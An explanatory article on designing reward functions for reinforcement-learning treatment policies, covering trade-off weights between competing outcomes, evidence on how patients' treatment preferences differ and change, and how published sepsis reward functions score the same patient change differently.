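# Specifying rewards for treatment decisions when objectives compete and patients' preferences differ or change

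## Why a learning system needs a reward function, and what a single one fixes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each choice alters the starting point for the next. A program learns, from records of past decisions or by trial and error, which choices lead to the best results over the whole sequence. Medicine involves many such sequences. A psychiatrist starts a patient on an antipsychotic drug, waits some months, then decides whether to change it. An intensive care doctor adjusts fluids and blood-pressure drugs from hour to hour. Statisticians call a plan for such care a dynamic treatment regime, which is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage, that adapts treatment to the patient's history. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average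 outcome if everyone in the population followed it.

Before a program can search for the best treatment regime, someone has to define "best". Researchers do this with a reward function, a rule that gives each treatment step or outcome a number, and the program looks for the regime with the highest expected sum. Choosing the numbers is simple enough when one outcome matters far more than the rest. But most treatments help in one respect and harm in another, so the numbers depend on a judgement about how much harm a given benefit is worth. That judgement may be wrong for a particular patient, or become wrong within a year as the patient's preferences change.

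### Learning backwards from the last decision

Treatment decisions are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each stage the patient is in some state, which is whatever the clinician knows and can act on, such as symptom score, body weight, and drugs already tried. The clinician gives a treatment, and the patient moves to a new state (the transition) with probabilities that depend on the old state and the treatment. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on the patient's current state.

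"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything in the patient's past that helps predict the next state and reward. Real patients do not fit this assumption neatly. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) apply the framework to a schizophrenia trial and rely on practitioners to suggest summaries of a patient's history that predict about as well as the full history would.

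To choose a treatment now, one has to know what it is worth once later treatments have played their part. The Q-function gives this value: the expected total reward of giving a treatment now and following a stated policy afterwards, which here means the best available policy. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, set out the calculation for a trial with two stages. Write h₁ and h₂ for the patient's history before each decision, a₁ and a₂ for the two treatments, and Y for the final outcome, with higher values better. Then

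Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | h₂, a₂]

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[max over a₂ of Q₂(h₂, a₂) | h₁, a₁]

The analyst starts with the last stage, regressing final outcomes on histories and second treatments to estimate Q₂. For each patient, the analyst then replaces the observed outcome with the highest outcome predicted for any second treatment. Regressing these predictions on first-stage histories and treatments gives an estimate of Q₁. The learned policy picks the treatment with the highest estimated Q at each stage.

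The substitution in the middle step is needed because some patients in a trial start on a sound drug and are then randomly assigned a poor one. If the analyst used their recorded outcomes, the poor second drug would count against the first. Fitted Q-iteration applies the same procedure to any number of stages, adding each stage's own reward as the calculation moves backwards.

The data come mainly from hospital records and from sequential multiple assignment randomised trials (SMARTs), in which researchers randomise patients again at later stages of treatment. Learning from either is called offline learning, because the program tries nothing new on patients. Zhao (2026), in a review titled *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that most work in the field is offline and retrospective. Hospital records are harder to learn from than trials. Zhao points out that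 the sickest patients in intensive care receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures only in part. A regression can then attribute the effects of an illness to the treatment given for it.

### Two drugs and one number

The calculation above has a single Y. Suppose instead that doctors care about two objectives, symptom relief and weight control, and score each from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. Drug A scores 80 on symptom relief and 30 on weight control, while Drug B scores 50 and 70, so neither drug is better on both.

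The common way to get back to one number is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results. With two objectives, one trade-off weight is enough. The second objective gets weight δ, between 0 and 1, and the first gets 1 − δ. Drug A is then worth 80(1 − δ) + 30δ, or 80 − 50δ, and drug B is worth 50 + 20δ. The two drugs are worth the same when 30 = 70δ, at δ ≈ 0.43.

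| Weight on weight control (δ) | Value of drug A | Value of drug B | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 52 | A |
| 0.43 | about 58.6 | about 58.6 | either |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 | B |
| 0.9 | 35 | 68 | B |

Moving δ from 0.05 to 0.40 does not change the recommendation, but moving it from 0.42 to 0.44 reverses it. This will confuse a designer who adjusts weights by intuition. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn that the relation between reward weights and outcomes may well be non-linear, so doubling the weight on an objective won't necessarily double how much of it is achieved.

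Some options drop out whatever the weights. Take a drug D that scores 45 on symptoms and 60 on weight control. B beats it on both, and D is therefore Pareto-dominated, the term for an option when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No trade-off has to enter the argument. A drug C that scores 60 and 50 is a less comfortable case. It beats B on symptoms and A on weight control, so neither dominates it. Yet its weighted value, 60 − 10δ, lies below A or below B at every δ. A patient who dislikes extremes might well choose C, and a learner with a weighted sum will never recommend it. (Lizotte and colleagues use "dominated" in a wider sense that would include C: not optimal for any preference.)

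So the form of the reward rules out some preferences before anyone picks a value for δ. In a weighted sum, one point of weight control is worth the same number of symptom points at every level. If the score falls evenly with each kilogram, a drug that makes every patient gain 5 kg also scores the same on average as one that makes half of them gain 10 kg and the rest nothing. Hayes and colleagues note that patients live with the results of their own treatment, not with an average over many courses, which is a reason to care about the difference between the two drugs.

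Analysts accept this crude form mostly because the backward calculation depends on it. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums at each stage, so an analyst can add up rewards starting from the last stage. This doesn't work for a patient who minds weight gain only beyond 10 kg. Gaining 6 kg in each of two stages crosses that line, although neither stage does so alone, so the best second treatment depends on how much the patient has already gained. The analyst can include the running total in the state, but Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) caution in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that such conversions can enlarge the set of states until the problem becomes intractable.

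Next suppose that patients disagree, with half at δ = 0.1 and half at δ = 0.9. A designer who uses the average, 0.5, which is no patient's actual weight, gives everyone drug B. The δ = 0.9 patients value drug B at 68 and the others value it at 52, for a mean of 60. If each patient gets the drug that suits their own weight, the values are 68 and 75 respectively, for a mean of 71.5.

The gain of 11.5 points depends on the strong assumption that patients' values share a scale, so that a point for one patient equals a point for another. Nothing in the trial data supports this. Ranking individual choice above B doesn't require a common scale, because by their own weights half the patients do better under individual choice and the other half do exactly as well. The scale becomes necessary when a hospital can offer only one of the two drugs and has to weigh one group's loss against the other's gain.

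### What outcome data leave open

A larger trial would estimate the 80, the 30, the 50 and the 70 more precisely, but it would not help determine δ. Lizotte and colleagues contrast this with the choice of state. Analysts can use the data to settle, at least in part, how to describe a patient, since some descriptions predict better than others, but they need to have a reward to predict first. The answer to "What is the right quantity to optimize?" depends on the objectives of the people making the decision, which outcome data alone do not contain. Testing the finished policy doesn't help either, because the test needs a measure of success, and choosing that measure raises the same question.

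Numbers in published reward functions can look more technical than they are. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a survey by Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), describes a reward for cancer treatment that assigns −60 to a patient's death and +15 to a cure. Taken by themselves, those figures make one extra death acceptable if it comes with more than four extra cures. Some oncologists might defend that trade-off, but it could not have been derived from survival data. The reward also needed thresholds and weights to balance efficacy against toxicity, and these were based on clinicians' personal experience, which varies between clinicians. Yu and colleagues considered it unclear how changing the numbers would change the learned treatment.

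The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. This suggests that a right number exists, even if it is hard to find. Roijers and colleagues answer that converting objectives to one number may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable in practice. The weights may be unknown when the system has to learn, or people may be unable to state them. Choosing weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. A patient who doesn't know their δ may have little trouble choosing between A and B after seeing the four scores. Even if the hypothesis holds for each patient, their reward functions may differ, so it doesn't justify giving all of them the same one.

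In the usual workflow, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, an engineer writes a reward function, runs the learner, looks at the resulting behaviour and rewrites the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this leaves the trade-off between objectives to engineers, who have no standing to make it. The result is also hard to question afterwards. A patient who is told only that B scored 60 and A scored 55 cannot see how the objectives were weighed, which is the only part the patient could have disputed.

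Offline learning weakens the workflow further. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) observes that when a program cannot safely explore new treatments, the behaviour of its policy depends heavily on the reward function used in training. An engineer can read the policy's recommendations but cannot see what would have happened to the patients had those recommendations been followed. Zhao proposes making sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis, in which the designer varies the weights and treats a qualitatively different policy after small changes as evidence of a specification problem. In the two-drug case, this check would flag a problem for a designer at δ = 0.45 but not for one at δ = 0.1.

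Laber and colleagues simulated patients with two treatments and two outcomes to see how much is lost when a policy uses the wrong weight. They compared policies built on a fixed weighted sum with what each patient's true weight would have favoured. One fixed sum weighted the outcomes equally, and the other gave the first outcome a quarter of the weight. When only 10% of patients faced treatments with sizeable effects in opposite directions, the fixed sums did well unless the weight was grossly wrong. When 45% or 80% did, a slightly wrong weight could bring losses close to those of an adversary who always picked the worst treatment from a screened shortlist. Near a switch point, however, even the worst choice may lose little. In the example above, a patient with δ = 0.40 who gets B loses 2 points, while a patient with δ = 0.1 loses 23. The simulation also left out measurement error and assumed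 that a weighted sum describes every patient's preferences. It does show that the loss depends on how often the objectives conflict, which they often do in chronic illness.

### Uncertain, different, changing

Three separate things can be wrong with a single δ, and they call for different remedies.

The weight may be uncertain even when a patient's preference is settled. If it is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, because drug A is better throughout that range. If it is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6, more information would be useful, and a clinician can ask the patient for it or show them both drugs.

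The weight δ may differ between patients. Averaging their values can do harm even when each is known precisely, as the population split between 0.1 and 0.9 shows. Better measurement therefore doesn't fix the problem with a single reward function, and the remedy has to let the recommendation vary with the patient.

A patient's δ may also change over time, which is called preference drift. Suppose a patient begins treatment with severe symptoms and δ = 0.2, and some months later has milder symptoms, has gained weight, and has δ = 0.7. Drug A is better in the first period and drug B in the second. If the periods count equally and the drugs' effects do not carry over, choosing by the current δ gives 70 + 64 = 134. Fixing δ at the average, 0.45, puts the patient on B throughout and gives 54 + 64 = 118. But weight gain does carry over. A patient who cares about it in the second period still has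 the kilograms gained from a choice made under the first period's δ, and it is far from clear which δ should be used to evaluate that choice. The standard backward calculation does not address this problem, because it needs a δ for the later stage before it can value the earlier one. Lizotte and colleagues treat δ as a part of the patient's state that never changes.

If a clinic surveys its patients about their preferences and the answers vary widely, the cause may be a poorly worded questionnaire, real disagreement between patients, or some patients being asked on good days and others on bad ones. Telling these causes apart requires asking the same patients repeatedly, and some survey methods make this easier than others.

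Medical research was slow to address preferences that change over time. In 2019, Yu and colleagues found very few medical studies that handled several objectives or learned from preferences. Those studies covered cancer, schizophrenia and the ordering of laboratory tests in intensive care, and all of them considered only static preferences or fixed objectives. Lizotte and colleagues cite earlier work by Natarajan and Tadepalli, from 2005, that stored a collection of policies for weights that change over time. More recent medical methods allow preferences to change. For example, *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) combines efficacy and toxicity in a weighted sum, estimates each patient's weight from questionnaire answers, and lets that weight change from one stage of treatment to the next.

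## Serious illness: how far patients' preferences differ and change

A single trade-off weight would do little harm if patients mostly agreed with each other and seldom changed their minds. Researchers in cancer and end-of-life care have tested both assumptions for decades, mainly to help doctors plan care. They ask people how much benefit would justify a harsh treatment, or which treatments they would refuse, and some ask again months later, but few report anything like a δ.

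### The same treatment, put to patients, doctors and the public

Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, described two hypothetical courses of chemotherapy, one with severe side effects and one with mild ones, to 100 patients at a London teaching hospital who had just learned that they had cancer. They put the same questions to 100 matched people without cancer, and to 148 cancer specialists, 790 general practitioners and 303 cancer nurses. Everyone stated the smallest benefit that would make the treatment worth having. These are the median answers for the treatment with severe side effects:

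| Type of benefit | Patients | Matched controls | Doctors and nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Added life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of symptom relief | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

The cure figures convert into weights. If cure and freedom from side effects are each scored from 0 to 1, with weights 1 − δ and δ, then treatment with a chance p of cure is worth (1 − δ)p and no treatment is worth δ. Someone who finds the two equally good therefore has δ = p/(1 + p), or about 0.01 for the median patient and 0.33 for the median control. If the real chance of cure were 10%, a program using the controls' weight would withhold a treatment that most of the patients wanted.

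The patients also disagreed with each other. For a 1% chance of cure, 53% of them would accept the severe treatment, compared with 19% of the controls.

Falling ill may change people's weights, but Slevin and colleagues compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone from health into illness. Their patients had all reached a unit that gives chemotherapy, so people who had already ruled it out were probably missing. The figures for professionals are even less reliable, because only 37% of the radiotherapists and 30% of the nurses replied.

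Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 American patients who had already had chemotherapy. Each heard about a woman with incurable lung cancer who was expected to live about four months without treatment. The interviewer asked whether, in her place, they would accept chemotherapy for one more week of life and, if they refused, raised the offer to one month, then 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. With severe side effects, five patients accepted chemotherapy for one week, while six or nine (the paper gives both figures) refused it even for 24 months. The median extra survival patients required was 9 months with severe side effects and 4.5 months with mild ones, whereas chemotherapy at the time added three months at best.

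A clinician could have predicted little of this from a patient's file. Older patients tended to want more benefit, but sex and type of hospital made little difference. A reward function that counted only survival and side effects would also have left out symptom relief, which mattered to many patients. For three extra months of life, 22% of the patients chose chemotherapy over supportive care, while 68% chose it for substantial relief of symptoms with no extra life.

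These patients had all accepted chemotherapy once, but most now said they would not choose it for its likely gain in survival. Silvestri and colleagues suggest that the experience may have changed the patients' minds, but also that the patients may never have made an informed choice. Only a quarter recalled anyone mentioning supportive care as an option.

### Turning an answer into a weight

The interview used a modified form of the time trade-off, a method that measures how bad something is by how much life a person would give up to avoid it. A patient who refused chemotherapy for 6 extra months but accepted it for 12 had a threshold of 9 months, the midpoint. If a reward function gives +1 for each extra month of life, a course of severe chemotherapy scores −9 for this patient, and the learned policy should offer it only when the expected gain is more than 9 months.

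That −9 comes from two yes-or-no answers. If the patient had refused 3 months and then, after some hesitation, accepted 6, the threshold would have been 4.5 months and the penalty half as large.

In the classic time trade-off, a person chooses between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in good health. Someone who finds 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with severe pain values a year with that pain at 0.7 of a healthy year. The standard gamble uses a risk of death instead of lost years. The person can either live with the pain for certain or take a treatment that will cure it or kill them immediately. If they find the two options equally good when the chance of a cure is 85%, they value life with the pain at 0.85.

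A person can answer the standard gamble and the time trade-off differently without making a mistake. Someone who dreads immediate death will accept the gamble only if the chance of cure is high, and someone who cares little about distant years will readily give them up in the trade-off. Answers to the standard gamble therefore reflect feelings about risk as well as pain, and answers to the time trade-off reflect feelings about the future as well as pain. Silvestri and colleagues accept that different methods often give different results and doubt whether any method accurately captures what patients think.

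In a discrete choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of treatments that differ in several ways at once, such as survival, nausea and hospital visits, and fit a statistical model to their choices, so nobody has to state a threshold. If an extra month of life adds 0.1 to a treatment's estimated appeal and severe nausea takes away 0.4, then people will on average accept severe nausea in exchange for about four extra months of life. Each person usually answers too few questions for a reliable individual estimate, so these weights tend to describe a group. Researchers have used other statistical models to infer individual patients' weights from questionnaires, for example in chronic back pain.

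Simple measures can give conflicting results about how stable patients' preferences are. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed 82 frail older people in South London, with questionnaires at the start and after 12 and 24 weeks. Participants rated six goals of care from 0 to 4, including extending life, remaining independent and staying out of hospital, and then named the most important one. The ratings looked steady. For five of the goals, at least 80% of participants never changed their rating by more than one point, and the figure for extending life was 61%. Yet 82% of participants changed their top goal at least once. The top goal changed between consecutive questionnaires 66% of the time, compared with the 83% expected if participants had picked at random.

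The unstable ranking is more worrying for anyone setting δ, because δ is also a relative measure. But even ratings that count as stable can change which treatment is recommended. Suppose a patient rates symptom relief 2 and weight control 3, and a clinician divides each rating by their sum to get the weights, so δ = 0.6. At the next visit the ratings are 3 and 2, so δ = 0.4. Both ratings are stable by Etkind and colleagues' criterion, since neither moved by more than one point. But in the earlier example of two drugs, the better choice switches at δ = 0.43, so this patient's recommendation would change from drug B to drug A.

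The same data could also reflect smaller changes in preference. Most participants considered five of the six goals important, so they were choosing a top goal from several they valued almost equally, and a change in that choice may not have meant much to them. Some participants whose questionnaire answers had changed told the interviewer that they expected their preferences to stay the same.

### What happens when researchers ask again

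In *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness*, Fried, Van Ness and colleagues (2007) followed 226 people aged 60 and over for two years. All had advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Participants imagined a flare-up of their illness that would be fatal without treatment. They said whether they would accept a burdensome treatment with a stated chance of death, and whether they would accept an easier one with a stated chance of severe disability.

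The overall proportions who would accept treatment hardly changed between the first and last interviews, and participants still differed widely in the risks they would take. Willingness to undergo burdensome treatment and willingness to risk severe cognitive disability both fell slightly. People with more disability, a poorer quality of life or a shorter life expectancy were less willing.

Individual preferences can change a lot even when the totals stay steady. When researchers interviewed 189 older people with the same illnesses at least every four months for up to two years, 35% became more willing to undergo burdensome treatment and then less willing, or the reverse. For treatments that risked physical or cognitive disability, nearly half reversed in this way. These reversals were more likely when a person's health varied, but they were also common when it didn't.

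Some studies found much more stability. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) surveyed 85 people aged 65 and over in Granada, Spain, about six kinds of illness, and 86% had not changed their preferences 18 months later. Illness and the death of a relative affected stability, but being in hospital did not. When 50 of the cancer patients in Slevin and colleagues' study repeated its questionnaire three months into treatment, their answers showed no significant differences, although comparing the group's answers could miss individuals who moved in opposite directions.

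*National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, used a large American survey of older adults from 2012 and 2018. Among people who at first would have rejected life-prolonging treatment, Physician's Weekly reports that 92% gave the same answer in the second survey for a scenario of severe disability, and 86% for one of severe pain. These figures are evidence against drift, but they need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 85% of people refuse treatment in every survey, then 85% of those who refused the first time would refuse again even if each person's two answers were unrelated.

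The largest recent collection of evidence on seriously ill patients challenges the assumption that their preferences are stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Earlier reviews, including one by Auriemma and colleagues in 2014, had supported the assumption of stability. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the studies available at the time, which had asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

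Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis were the main predictors of a change in preferences. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards preferring quality of life over length of life. None of the nine studies that examined age found a link between age and changes in preferences. Having planning conversations between interviews did not make preferences more stable.

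Depression may lower the weight a patient puts on survival, and that lower weight may be a real preference for as long as the depression lasts. Better measurement can't settle whether a treatment policy should follow that preference, especially if treating the depression would change it.

### Real changes and apparent ones

Suppose a patient's preference never changes, but at each interview the patient has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer because of tiredness or a badly worded question. With two interviews, 18% of such patients will appear to have changed their minds. With seven, the largest number in any study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, 52% will appear to have done so at least once. These errors alone could therefore cause a study to be classified as showing unstable preferences.

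Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study as instability and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Among the 15 studies of good quality, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose stated preferences changed. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference. Murali and colleagues take the association with additional assessments as evidence that preferences are highly dynamic, but noise would produce the same pattern. If slow drift were the main cause, longer studies should have found more change.

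Fifteen studies are too few to settle this, and Murali and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Some of the studies also counted patients who dropped out as having stable preferences, which would make change look rarer than it was. Preferences may really change quickly. The review cites work in which terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings rose and fell with their health and emotions.

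Better evidence of lasting change comes from *The stability of older adults' judgments of fates better and worse than death*, in which Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and colleagues asked older adults to judge severe conditions such as coma or chronic uncontrolled pain. For four of the five most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who had called the condition worse than death called it better than death at follow-up. Noise would produce some of that movement, because people selected for an extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme second one. But judgments became less stable as the time between interviews grew. Careless answers are as likely after a month as after a year, so this looks more like gradual change in people's views, unless those who returned sooner simply remembered their earlier answers.

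A patient's choice can change while δ stays the same. Suppose a patient weighs cure against side effects as in the chemotherapy example, with δ = 0.09, and so accepts treatment when the chance of cure is at least about 10%. This patient accepts treatment at 20% but refuses it after learning that the chance has fallen to 5%, because the prognosis has changed. A learning system should represent that change in the patient's state and the predicted outcomes. A designer who also adjusted the reward would count it twice.

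Many of the reported changes could have occurred without any change in the patients' weights. In three of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and better information alone could change such a patient's choice. Fried and colleagues' questions are more informative about the weights because they state the chances of death or disability.

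Most research in the area records choices about particular treatments. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 48 measures of preference in 39 studies. Twenty-six of the measures were about treatments, and only five were about weighing quality of life against length of life, the closest equivalent to δ. Only two studies specifically recruited people over 80, and in the 20 that recorded race or ethnicity, 89% of participants were white.

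Patients may also come to use a rating scale differently. Someone who rates their fatigue 7 out of 10 before chemotherapy may rate the same fatigue 5 afterwards, because they have since learned what 10 feels like. Quality-of-life researchers call this recalibration. It is one form of response shift, a change in the standards, priorities or concepts behind a person's answers. Another form is reprioritisation, where the order of importance the person gives their goals changes. A system that learns from symptom scores should ignore or correct for recalibration but respond to reprioritisation. Two ratings taken months apart aren't enough to distinguish them.

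To separate random errors from real changes in preference, researchers can repeat the question after a week or two, while the patient's health is steady, and again after several months. Suppose 15% of patients reverse their answer at the short interval and 35% at six months. The share whose preference really changed is larger than the 20-point difference, because errors also hide some real changes. If r is the short-term reversal rate and c is the share whose preference really changed, the expected reversal rate at six months is r + c(1 − 2r), so c is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody's preference really changes within the two weeks. Etkind and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assume test–retest reliability for their own questions.

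In the same study, researchers could randomly assign patients to short or long intervals between interviews while keeping the number of interviews equal, so that the effects of extra interviews would not be mistaken for drift. They could ask patients to choose between treatments with fixed outcomes, which avoids most of the problems with rating scales, and record patients' health, mood and expected prognosis each time. To detect recalibration, researchers can also ask patients to re-rate their earlier condition. If the new rating differs from the original, patients' standards may have changed, or they may be misremembering their condition.

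A clinic that wants to keep δ up to date faces the same problem with fewer answers to work from. If it resets the weight after every questionnaire, some patients near a switch point will change drugs because of one careless reply. Averaging the last few replies makes this less likely but delays the response to patients who really have changed their minds.

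## Sepsis in intensive care: one disease, many reward functions

Patients with sepsis are often too ill to state their preferences, and their doses may change several times a day. Researchers who design treatment policies for them have therefore chosen the rewards themselves. Several groups have worked on the same decisions with similar records, but their reward functions can score the same change in a patient's condition differently, one as an improvement and another as a decline.

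### The decisions and the records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs run short of oxygen. Doctors give intravenous fluids, and if these don't restore the pressure, they add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional rule, which is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and usually to give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight before starting a vasopressor. But a single target no longer seems right for every patient, and specialists still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors, since too much of either can do harm.

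*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem in a way that many later papers share. It uses data on 17,898 patients, 2,315 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The data run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour windows, so each patient contributes at most 18 decisions. The state consists of 48 measurements, such as heart rate, age and blood chemistry. The program learns offline, and for each window it chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments.

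### Three rewards from 2017 to 2019

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known early system, in 2018. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes its reward as +100 for a patient who survived for 90 days and −100 for one who died, with a discount of 0.99 per step. A death 18 steps away therefore counts as about −83 at the time of the decision. Apart from this mild discount, the program maximises the chance of survival, and any other positive number would have worked as well as 100. The reward gives no weight to anything else, so a survivor who needs dialysis for life scores the same as one who recovers fully.

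Raghu and colleagues kept a reward for survival, +15 or −15 at the end of the stay, and added a smaller one for each window:

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

SOFA scores organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores worse. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh maps any change to a value between −1 and 1, so a single extreme lactate reading can't lower the reward by more than 2 points. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and wanted the rewards for each window to stay small compared with the final 15 points. That aim concerns the size of the rewards and doesn't settle how much a given fall in lactate should count relative to a change in organ failure.

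In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-picked constants with a prediction. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of death, f(o), from a patient's current observations, and rewarded any fall in its log-odds:

r = log[f(o) / (1 − f(o))] − log[f(o′) / (1 − f(o′))]

Here o′ stands for the observations in the next window. (The equation as printed multiplies one term by an extra f(o′), and Riachi and colleagues repeat it, but it doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' own description of the reward as a change in log-odds.)

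This reward contains a less visible trade-off too. Lowering a patient's predicted risk from 12% to 2% earns 1.90, while lowering it from 50% to 40% earns 0.41. Either change would save ten lives among a hundred such patients, but the first earns nearly five times as much. The predictor was also right in only 73.1% of test cases, so some of the rewarded improvements will have meant little.

The system in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (2018) used the log-odds of death as a cost and summed it over the stay. If a patient's risk of death stays at 10%, then in each window Peng and colleagues' reward is zero, while this system's total cost falls by 2.2. Its developers took the measure from their clinical colleagues and said that relatively little clinical literature covered what sepsis treatment should optimise.

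### One step, scored twice

Suppose that in one window a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 while lactate rises by 0.2. With Raghu and colleagues' constants, the fall in SOFA adds 0.25 to the reward and the rise in lactate subtracts 2 × tanh(0.2), or 0.395. The total is about −0.14, so by this measure the patient has got worse.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two measurements with a different formula:

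r = −0.1 × (current SOFA) − 1 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Survival earns +25 at the end and death −25. The printed formula subtracts the next lactate value from itself, which would always give zero, but the text makes clear that the term should be the change in lactate. The same patient now loses 0.8 for starting at a SOFA of 8, gains 2 for the fall in SOFA and loses 0.395 for the change in lactate. The total is about +0.81, so this reward function scores the change as an improvement.

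A change in the reward's sign doesn't necessarily change the policy, because the program only compares treatments with each other. So suppose a second treatment would have left SOFA at 8 and lactate unchanged.

| Constants | SOFA falls by 2, lactate rises by 0.2 | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | −0.14 | −0.025 |
| Wang and colleagues | +0.81 | −0.80 |

The order of the treatments also reverses. If one ignores the discount and any later windows, the final rewards show how large a difference in survival would change the program's choice. Raghu and colleagues set survival and death 30 points apart, so the program picks the treatment that changes nothing unless the other raises the chance of survival by more than 0.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues set them 50 points apart, and the program picks the treatment that lowers SOFA unless it reduces the chance of survival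 by more than 3.2 percentage points.

Few clinicians would guess from the formulas how either reward function weighs lactate against SOFA. With Raghu and colleagues' constants, a lactate rise of 0.1 mmol/L, the smallest step laboratories usually report, lowers the reward by 0.20, more than the 0.125 added when SOFA falls by a whole point. With Wang and colleagues' constants, lactate has to rise by about 0.55 mmol/L to cancel the reward for a one-point fall in SOFA.

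### Proxies as hints and proxies as goals

Designers add SOFA and lactate to the reward because survival is a sparse outcome. A patient's record may contain 18 decisions but only one result, which comes after the last decision. Depending on how sick they are, patients may survive poor treatment or die despite good treatment, so a program needs many records to learn which doses helped. Proxy measures such as SOFA give it feedback every few hours.

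But a proxy can also change what the program optimizes. If lower lactate matters only because it makes survival more likely, the final reward already covers that benefit, and a separate reward for lactate counts it twice.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to use a proxy without this side effect. Their method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the patient's state, such as the patient's estimated chance of survival, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Over a whole stay, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the best policy stays the same. The proxy serves as a hint that speeds up learning. Riachi and colleagues point out that neither Raghu's reward nor Peng's has this form.

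The lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' formula gives a higher reward for a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery than for no deterioration at all. Suppose lactate jumps by 2 in one window, which subtracts 1.93 points, and then falls by 0.5 in each of the next four, which adds 3.70. Lactate is back where it started, but the total reward has risen by 1.77 points, about as much as for a 14-point fall in SOFA. Nothing suggests that a policy has learned to exploit this.

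Another problem with using SOFA as a goal is that part of it records treatment. Its cardiovascular component rises when a patient starts on a vasopressor, so a reward that penalises a rise in SOFA also penalises prescribing the drug, whether or not it helps.

### What the programs recommended

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. Raghu and colleagues' policy used vasopressors sparingly, much as doctors did, for patients with SOFA scores up to 15. Above 15, its choices differed from the doctors', and Riachi and colleagues report that the policy recommended lower doses of both fluid and vasopressors for severely ill patients.

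Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of patients with such high scores, and suggested that their model might not be suitable for them. Riachi and colleagues relate a fuller explanation from Omer Gottesman and colleagues. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the records show very sick patients receiving large doses and scoring badly, but not what happens to such patients without treatment. The program can then overestimate how well these patients would do on low doses. Penalties on SOFA make this worse by lowering the reward for the patients who get the most treatment, but a reward for survival alone wouldn't remove the problem, because those patients also die more often.

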